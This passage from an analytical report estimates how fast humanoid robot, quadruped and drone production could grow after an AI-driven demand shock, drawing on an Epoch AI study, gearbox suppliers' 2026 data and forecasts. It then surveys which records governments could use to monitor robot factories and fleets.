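6,000 / 70,000 ≈ 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year

10,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

The lower estimate of the factory space needed is about 10 square kilometres, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. But RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, and at that output per square foot, the same production would need at least 1.4 billion square feet (about 130 square kilometres). The lower estimate is still reasonable for a factory that works as planned, because car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot.

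The staffing estimate is weaker. Denain and Rivière expect the 20 factories to need 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, based on battery and car plants. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same number of workers per square foot across 110 million square feet would be almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière point out that larger factories need fewer people per robot, but the total would have to fall to less than a sixth of that figure to reach even the top of their range. Companies could train workers while the factories are being built, so a shortage of workers need not add to the delay if recruiting starts early.

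### Why gearboxes run out first

An electric motor spins fast but with little force. A precision reducer, the gearbox between the motor and a robot's joint, trades speed for torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and strain wave gears, also called harmonic reducers, fit into small spaces such as wrists.

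Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly production of each part by the number in a fairly simple humanoid. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and the robot needs six of one and four of the other:

Planetary: 3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids

Cycloidal: 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids

| Part | Humanoids a year that present supply allows |
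|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million each |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The supply of cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring is far from limiting humanoid production. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them.

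The real ceiling is below 500,000, because industrial arms and other machines also need reducers. More dexterous hands could lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Finger joints need much smaller reducers than other joints, and existing suppliers may have too little capacity to make them. But work in warehouses and light factories often doesn't require such hands, and with good software a robot can do precise work using a simple gripper.

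Reducer production can also grow. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, compared with nanometres for computer chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Expansion plans suggest that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which Denain and Rivière think would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock.

Humanoid makers may soon reach the ceiling of 500,000 robots a year. They shipped at an annual rate of about 64,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint. If shipments keep doubling every six to eight months, three more doublings will bring them to that level during 2028. Gearbox makers would have to order extra machinery in 2027 to be ready, so their investment that year will be a good sign of whether they expect the trend to continue.

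### A demand shock at the end of 2027

In the study's main scenario, robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when makers are producing about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. The humanoid figure looks realistic, because an annual rate of 64,000 in the third quarter of 2026 would grow to about 230,000 by then if it doubled every nine months, as Denain and Rivière assume. They estimate annual production rates for the end of 2030 both from past shocks and from the limits on factories and parts.

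| | From past shocks | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The estimates based on physical limits are lower mainly because makers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Parts supplies would also take about a year to start improving. That leaves only two of the three years for humanoid production at full speed.

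A comparison with the trend shows how hard such a shock could be to see in output figures. If nothing changed at the end of 2027 and humanoid production simply went on doubling every nine months, it would reach

200,000 × 2<sup>36/9</sup> = 3.2 million a year

by the end of 2030. The range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable after a shock is no higher than this. If factories and gearboxes held makers back that much, production would not speed up at all, although buyers were desperate for robots. Prices, waiting lists and orders for parts would reveal the change instead.

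Market researchers expect much slower growth. IDC's raised forecast for 2030 is a little over 750,000 humanoids, a quarter of the trend figure. The Asterisk conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* includes an estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or more robots. This is closer to the Epoch AI study than it appears. If makers reached 7.5 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled output annually, they would have built another 100 million by about spring 2034, more than six years after the shock. Slower growth after 2030 would easily extend that time to ten years.

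### What faster builders would change

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They do not model one run by superhuman AI, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. Capable humanoids could help build factories and make parts, but only after makers had delivered many of them, so the first few waves of production would take about as long as they estimate.

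AI management could have an effect sooner, because it would not have to wait for new robots. A system that planned construction, found substitute suppliers and helped technicians get a production line working might shorten even the first factory project. The six to nine months for a Chinese plant is therefore an estimate of how much notice people would have if only the robots had improved. If AI had also become much better at running companies, the notice could be shorter, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

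### The order in which signs would appear

A robot maker planning a large factory has to secure gearboxes before the building is ready, since its suppliers may need a year to expand. It then builds the factory, installs the machines, makes its first robots and, some time later, reaches volume production. The last step can be slow. Fortune reported that Musk expects output to follow an S-curve that rises more slowly the more new parts and steps a product has.

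Figure's recent experience shows that output can rise quickly, and that a maker can easily exaggerate the rise. CNMRA, a robotics industry site, reports that Figure went from one robot a day to one an hour within 120 days, and calls this a 24-fold increase. But Figure expected to build only about 55 robots a week, compared with the 168 that a line making one an hour around the clock would produce, so the real increase was more like eight- to elevenfold. A year after Figure announced that the line could make 12,000 robots a year, the line was running at about a quarter of that rate.

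These cases and the study's construction times suggest the following lead times. They are rough, especially in the last column.

| Sign | Time until first output | Time until volume output |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers take large orders and expand | Up to a year | A year or more |
| Construction starts in China | 6–12 months | 1–2 years |
| Construction starts in the West | 2 years or more | 2.5 years or more |
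| Refit of a car plant starts | 6–10 months | 1–2 years |
| Machines go into the building | Up to a year | Up to 2 years |
| First robots leave the line | None | 4 months to more than a year |

If the shock came at the end of 2027 and Chinese companies broke ground in January 2028, the first robots from the new plants would appear between July and October, and volume production would follow in 2029. Research firms' shipment counts would show the first increase around the end of 2028. IFR would publish its annual figures for 2029 in September 2030, if it kept its present schedule. Someone who followed factory construction would know about the surge more than two years before then.

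Idle capacity could remove much of the warning that factory construction would otherwise give. Agility, Figure and 1X have announced factories with a combined capacity of 32,000 robots a year, far more than they make. Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to make a million a year. If better software suddenly made these companies' robots worth buying, they could raise production without building new factories, and the first sign would be new orders for parts.

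### Gearbox makers in 2026

China's two largest makers of harmonic reducers for robots publish enough data to test whether such orders are already rising. Shipments at Laifual, the smaller of the two, rose 112 percent to 239,500 in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026). Laifual used 95 percent of its capacity and at the end of July had orders for more than 400,000 reducers, or about nine months of production at the roughly 45,000 a month it could make.

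Humanoids were an important source of the new demand. Laifual's shipments of reducers no wider than 52 millimetres, which suit humanoids' smaller joints, rose from about 5,800 to 25,400 units, or from 5.1 to 10.6 percent of its total. This growth is a better sign of humanoid production than growth in the company's total shipments, since most of its larger reducers probably go into industrial arms.

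Laifual is adding capacity, but not at the speed of a surge. Its monthly capacity rose from 13,400 reducers in January 2023 to 39,600 in December 2025, according to a company announcement, JCN Newswire's *来福谐波招股进行中* (2026). At that rate, capacity doubles every 22 months. A plant that opened in August 2025 provided part of the increase.

The market leader, Leaderdrive (绿的谐波), has delayed a project that would add a million reducers a year. In July it moved the completion date from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. Yicai's *绿的谐波：募投项目“新一代精密传动装置智能制造项目”延期至2028年12月31日* (2026) attributes the delay to low use of the company's existing plant in earlier years. The project was only 8.39 percent complete, according to Securities Times' *定增募投扩产项目进度仅8.39% “大牛股”绿的谐波拟赴港融资*.

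Leaderdrive could make 640,000 reducers in 2025 and used 68 percent of that capacity, according to CFi.CN's *人形机器人需求爆发 绿的谐波产能扩张抢占万亿空间* (2026). It had used about 43 percent the year before, a figure implied by CFi.CN's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026). The unused capacity in 2025 could have made about 205,000 more reducers. The Epoch AI figures imply 12 harmonic reducers per humanoid, so Leaderdrive could have equipped another 17,000 humanoids without any construction for outsiders to notice. That is more humanoids than the world made that year, by the study's estimate.

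The delay is some evidence against an imminent surge, since a company that expected one would want the plant early. But Leaderdrive may be wrong. Its revenue growth rose from 39 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the third quarter, which 绿的谐波's *2026年第三季度报告（更正后）* (2026) attributes partly to humanoids and similar robots. It also plans to raise money in Hong Kong, partly for more capacity. Bringing the million-unit project forward would be a more convincing sign of a surge than another quarter of high sales.

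Industry forecasts project faster growth than these plans. China's shipments of harmonic reducers for robots will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030, according to a forecast in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). That would be a 15-fold rise in five years, within the range that Denain and Rivière expect only after a demand shock.

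The 2025 figure also suggests that the study's ceiling for harmonic reducers may be too high. The study assumes a world supply of 12 million, which covers every country and every use but is more than eight times China's shipments for robots. If humanoid makers could obtain only 1.4 million, they would run out of harmonic reducers at about 117,000 humanoids a year, well before they ran out of the other two types.

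Evidence on planetary reducers, one of the two types with the lowest ceiling in the study, is more limited. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that these reducers led growth at the gearbox maker Apex Dynamics in the first half of 2026. *TBI Motion taps humanoid robot demand with small-batch shipments* (Liao, 2026) reports that TBI Motion, another supplier, had begun to ship humanoid parts by June, but only in small batches.

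Orders for parts can overstate or understate robot production. RoboHorizon reports that shares in Sanhua, a Chinese supplier, soared in October 2025 after traders heard it had won a $685 million order for actuators, enough for 180,000 robots. Sanhua then denied the report. Orders can also change when the number of robots does not. Huxiu describes a Leaderdrive customer that stopped building its own robots in 2024, bought finished ones instead, and went back to building some of them in 2025. Leaderdrive's sales to that customer fell and then recovered. Unitree, which has been buying many of its reducers from Leaderdrive, is developing its own. If it stopped buying them, demand at independent suppliers would fall even if Unitree were making more robots.

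### Rare-earth magnets

Most servo motors contain strong magnets made from rare-earth metals. Denain and Rivière do not list magnets separately, but they calculate that the supply of servo motors would limit production to 4.5 million humanoids, which suggests that the quantity of magnets is not an early limit. The greater risk is political, because China makes most of these magnets and began requiring export licences for several kinds in April 2025. A Western company with a finished factory and plenty of gearboxes could still be unable to get motors.

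In March 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave only a 30 percent chance that less than three-quarters of the European Union's magnet imports would come from China in 2030, according to a forecast shown with Metaculus' *What will be China's share of rare earth production in 2030?* (2023). Magnet sales would be a poor early sign of a robot surge because electric cars and wind turbines use so many magnets that a few hundred thousand humanoids would hardly change the total.

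### Drones would give less notice

Drone makers can start production without a large factory. Ukrainian production of FPV drones began in small workshops and grew to more than two million a year. Denain and Rivière therefore expect drone production to respond within the first year after a shock, while humanoid makers would still be building factories. The supply of propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually limit drone output, but propellers are much easier to mass-produce than gearboxes.

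Hundreds of workshops are harder to find than one construction site, so someone who relied on tracking factory construction could miss the whole increase in drone production. Orders for propellers, motors and flight electronics would be better evidence. But civilian customers already buy millions of drones a year, so a rise in those orders would not show what the drones were for.

Most drones cannot weld a beam or load a machine, so they matter less for physical production than as a warning about other simple robots. Like drones, a cheap wheeled robot with one arm might be assembled from standard parts in ordinary workshops. If such robots were good enough for many jobs, the long lead times for humanoids would matter little.

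### Forecasts on Metaculus

Alongside the study, Epoch AI and Metaculus published a series of questions about the future of robotics. The table combines forecasts that Metaculus showed on 5 December 2026 with older ones from three other Metaculus questions: *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*, and *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024).

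| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 | December 2026 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 | December 2026 |
| When will robots be able to build a personal computer on their own? | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
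| When will robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 | December 2026 |
| Will a general-purpose robot that learns from video cost under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% | 112 | July 2026 |
| How many humanoids will makers sell for household tasks before 2031? | 3.47 million | 23 | October 2025 |
| Will one country's forces deploy 5,000 quadrupeds in a war zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 | December 2026 |
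| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 | December 2026 |

The forecasters think the $500 billion project is likely, and it would be the most conspicuous signal possible. But until construction began, it would warrant skepticism, as robot makers' targets do.

The dates for computers and houses suggest that robots able to do most manual work will arrive later than the end of 2027, when the Epoch AI scenario begins. A later shock could give less warning, because if humanoid production had already reached millions a year by then, makers would have more factories, more suppliers and probably more idle capacity to draw on.

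Most of these forecasts come from a few dozen people or fewer, and they can change quickly. In October 2025 forecasters put the chance of the cheap general-purpose robot at 45 percent, and nine months later they put it at 74 percent. The forecast of household sales is also high compared with the Epoch AI trend. If production doubled every nine months from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, makers would have built about 3.5 million humanoids of all kinds by the end of 2030, and nearly all of them would have to go to households for the sales forecast to come true.

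## Who can see robot fleets and factories, and what governments could do

Factory construction could give more than two years' notice of a surge in humanoid output, but only to someone who notices the building work and knows what the plant will make. Governments already hold several kinds of records that could help. The most complete count may soon come from China, where the industry ministry has drafted rules that would give every new robot a registered code. The United States took two measures against foreign robots in 2026, but neither produces a count. Few people have proposed monitoring robot production as a warning of AI-driven growth, and the official schemes serve other purposes.

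### Trade, permits and company accounts

| Record | Who holds it | How often it changes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records | Customs agencies | Monthly | Robots that stay in the country that made them |
| Building permits | Local governments | With each application | Many refits, and often what the plant will make |
| Power connections | Utilities and grid operators | With each application, often in confidence | Plants that use an existing connection |
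| Satellite and aerial images | Space agencies, imaging companies, drone pilots | Up to daily from commercial satellites and drones, every few days for free satellite images | Everything under a roof |
| Company filings | Stock exchanges and their regulators | Quarterly or half-yearly | Private companies, and products that a company does not report separately |
| Product registration | China's industry ministry | Within about a month, under the draft rules | Robots that makers do not register |

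Customs figures are the quickest of these sources to show a trend. China exported robots worth $1.742 billion in 2025, 52 percent more than the year before, according to a robot export guide from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026). Industrial robot exports then rose by only 18.6 percent in the first half of 2026, to 6.29 billion yuan, according to 人民网's *国产机器人成外贸出口“新名片”* (2026). If both figures cover the same machines, export growth slowed while humanoid shipments were nearly quadrupling. Both figures measure value, so falling prices could hide a rise in the number of robots exported. Export figures also leave out the 195,000 robots that Chinese brands installed in China in 2025, which is a larger gap.

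For the United States, imports of the machines that make robot parts might be more informative than imports of robots. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, calculates that the country imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. She found no confirmed American high-volume maker of small-module gear grinders, which finish gears with small teeth. A company opening an American robot gearbox plant would probably have to import these grinders, and they would pass through customs before the plant made anything. Makers of other small gears buy them too, so a rise in imports would only be a reason to investigate further.

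One advantage of company filings is that executives risk penalties for lying in them. The Chinese gearbox makers' accounts also included figures that no robot survey collects, on capacity, orders and delayed projects. But Figure and 1X are private, and Tesla does not report how much it spends on Optimus.

### Robot factories and data centres seen from above

Outside researchers, including Epoch AI, already track large AI data centres using satellite images and permits. The number and size of the cooling units on or beside the buildings show roughly how much heat the computers give off, and therefore how much electricity they use. Researchers can then estimate the computing power inside. In the United States, they can check these estimates against permits for backup generators.

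The largest robot factories would be just as easy to find. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 10 square kilometres, so a factory that makes 500,000 a year would cover half a square kilometre. Building it would take months in China and years in the West, so one clear image a month would be enough to track construction.

Smaller plants are much harder to identify. At the same output per square foot, a factory making 50,000 humanoids a year would need

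50,000 / 0.09 ≈ 560,000 square feet,

or about five hectares. That is one large warehouse, yet its output would not be far below the annual rate of 64,000 at which the whole world shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. Agility's RoboFab is smaller still. In the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph most land about every five days, it would fill some 65 pixels.

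A robot factory also has no outdoor equipment comparable to a data centre's cooling units. Assembling and testing robots takes about as much power as other light manufacturing, so neither heat nor electricity use would show how many robots a plant makes, or whether it makes robots at all. Finished robots fit inside closed trailers, so they can't be counted from aerial photographs the way finished cars in open yards can.

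When a company converts an existing building, there isn't even construction work to see from above. Tesla put its Optimus line into a building where it had been making cars, and the roof could look the same before and after. Images are therefore most useful once an announcement, a permit or a supplier's accounts have identified the site.

### China's robot identification codes

In May 2026, a standards committee under China's industry ministry launched a national platform for registering humanoid robots. Each robot gets a 29-character code for its country, company, product and serial number, according to IT之家 (2026). Xinhua reports that the standard requires every humanoid sold or used in China to be registered. By early June, the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies.

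That number is plausible, since Counterpoint's estimates imply that makers shipped roughly 34,000 humanoids worldwide between the start of 2025 and the end of May 2026, nearly all of them Chinese. The comparison is rough because some codes may belong to older robots or to machines still in a warehouse. Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* also describes the scheme as covering two-legged robots, while market researchers include some wheeled robots.

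On 5 November the ministry published draft rules that would extend the codes to all kinds of robots, including factory arms, and it invited comments until 5 December. CFi.CN's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) describes the procedure. A maker applies for codes, marks each robot before it leaves the factory and registers the code within 20 working days. The platform cancels any code that the maker has not registered by 31 January of the following year. Makers must also register the serial numbers of robots they sold before the rules took effect.

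If the ministry adopts the draft, it will have a count of Chinese robot production that is about a month old, while IFR's annual figures come out nine months after the year ends. Other governments might not benefit, because press accounts of the draft mention no plan to publish totals.

One provision could alert the ministry to rapid growth in production. A maker's applications for codes in a year should generally not exceed 300 percent of its actual output the year before, and a maker that wants more has to submit evidence such as production records. Output that triples in a year doubles every 7.6 months. UBTECH would have exceeded the limit in 2026, because it shipped about 4,200 humanoids in nine months after selling 1,079 in total by the end of 2025. Such growth is common among humanoid makers, so the ministry would learn little from their requests for extra codes. It would be much more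 surprising if a large maker of industrial arms needed three times as many codes. New makers can base their applications on design reports for their factories, so the ministry would see their planned capacity before they produce anything.

The humanoid platform could also help track robots after delivery. It logs joint wear, battery status and AI training data, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. Joints wear faster the more a robot works, so statisticians could use these logs to estimate hours worked, which shipment counts don't measure. The platform also covers decommissioning and recycling, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). With reliable records of scrapped robots, statisticians could calculate the stock of robots in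 use without assuming a service life.

It is unclear how completely makers will supply such data. According to Xinhua, the committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, argued that quality control has to keep up with the industry's growth, and gave liability for accidents as an example. Each robot's record can help with quality control and liability even if nobody adds the records up.

### American restrictions on foreign robots

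In September 2025, the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The department invited comments on several subjects, including whether foreigners could "weaponize" the capabilities of foreign-built robots, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. It requested this information once and did not create a regular survey.

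The investigation should have ended by May 2026, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), the president's proclamation of 28 October, dates the department's report to the previous 90 days, so the investigation ran at least two months late. The president found that the imports threatened national security but set no tariffs. Officials have until 26 April 2027 to negotiate with trading partners. In EconoTimes' account, the only reporting duty is for those officials to describe their progress.

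The other measure came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. The definition includes robot vacuum cleaners, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Is Banning Foreign Robots* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that companies may keep importing models the FCC approved before the listing, but any new model or variant needs a new authorisation, which listed equipment cannot get without a special exemption.

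FCC records therefore show which models companies may sell but not how many they sell. The listing also makes American import figures a worse guide to world production. Most humanoids sold in the United States come from abroad, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad*, so imports could fall while Chinese factories make more robots than ever. A ban on federal purchases, like the one that already applies to Chinese drones, would restrict buyers but wouldn't provide a count of robots either.

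### Reporting, inspections and controls on parts

A government could get a robot count from a small number of companies. Counterpoint estimates that AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. Monthly reports from a dozen robot makers and a dozen gearbox makers would cover most of the industry. These reports could include how many units each company built, how many it kept for its own use and how much capacity it was adding. IFR's voluntary survey collects only some of this.

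Inspectors could learn things that robot counts don't show, such as how many people still work in a robot factory and whether robots have begun to build robots. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent. Countries declare civilian plants that make more than set amounts of certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit some of them. But those inspectors can test for a banned substance, while robot factories make legal goods and nobody has defined what would count as a violation.

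Controls on parts would be the most forceful option. China's export licences for magnets already let officials see who is buying them and stop a sale. A country that restricted exports of precision gearboxes could slow a build-up abroad until buyers developed their own, but it would also slow ordinary automation. An order for 60,000 harmonic reducers could equip 5,000 humanoids, at the 12 each that Epoch AI's figures imply, or 10,000 small robot arms with one in each of six joints.

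The same ambiguity affects any threshold based on growth. A rule that halted makers whose output tripled would have stopped much of the humanoid industry in 2026, although most of the robots went to research, data collection and entertainment. Companies would have lost sales, and officials would have found it harder to be taken seriously the next time.

Western governments also cannot require robot makers in China to report, and China has little reason to share its register with a country that treats Chinese robots as a security threat. Makers everywhere would worry that figures on their output and customers might reach competitors.

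These objections are strong against controls but much weaker against confidential reporting. If a threshold wrongly leads officials to ask a company why it ordered so many gearboxes, the mistake wastes a few days' work. The evidence in late 2026 supports collecting the figures but not using them to restrict production.

### Hiding or exaggerating a build-up

Small build-ups would be easy to hide. A company could make 50,000 humanoids a year in one ordinary warehouse, or spread the work over several, and need only about a tenth of the world's annual output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. It could buy them through subsidiaries that also supply makers of industrial arms. A million humanoids a year would need about 10 million of these reducers, twice what the world now makes. Suppliers would have to build plants and order machine tools, and too many people would know about it to keep it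 secret. A state that owned the whole supply chain could keep the purchases out of published accounts, but it would still have to construct the buildings.

The most serious gap is robots that stay with the company that built them, because these would matter most if factories began to expand themselves. Under the Chinese draft, makers mark a robot before it leaves the factory, so robots that stayed to work where they were built might never need a code. There would also be no sale, export or delivery to record.

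Exaggeration is easier, and officials have reasons for it as well as makers. Local officials want to show that their subsidies worked, and a government might want rivals to think its industry is ahead. A maker could apply for far more codes than it needs, so registered codes are better evidence than applications. It could also open a large building and leave most of it empty.

The best defence against false production figures is to compare records kept by different parties. A factory making 100,000 humanoids a year would use about a million planetary and cycloidal reducers, a fifth of world supply. If no reducer maker's accounts showed sales on that scale, the company would have to be making its own reducers or overstating its output. An investor or a customs officer could check which by asking to see its gear-grinding machines.
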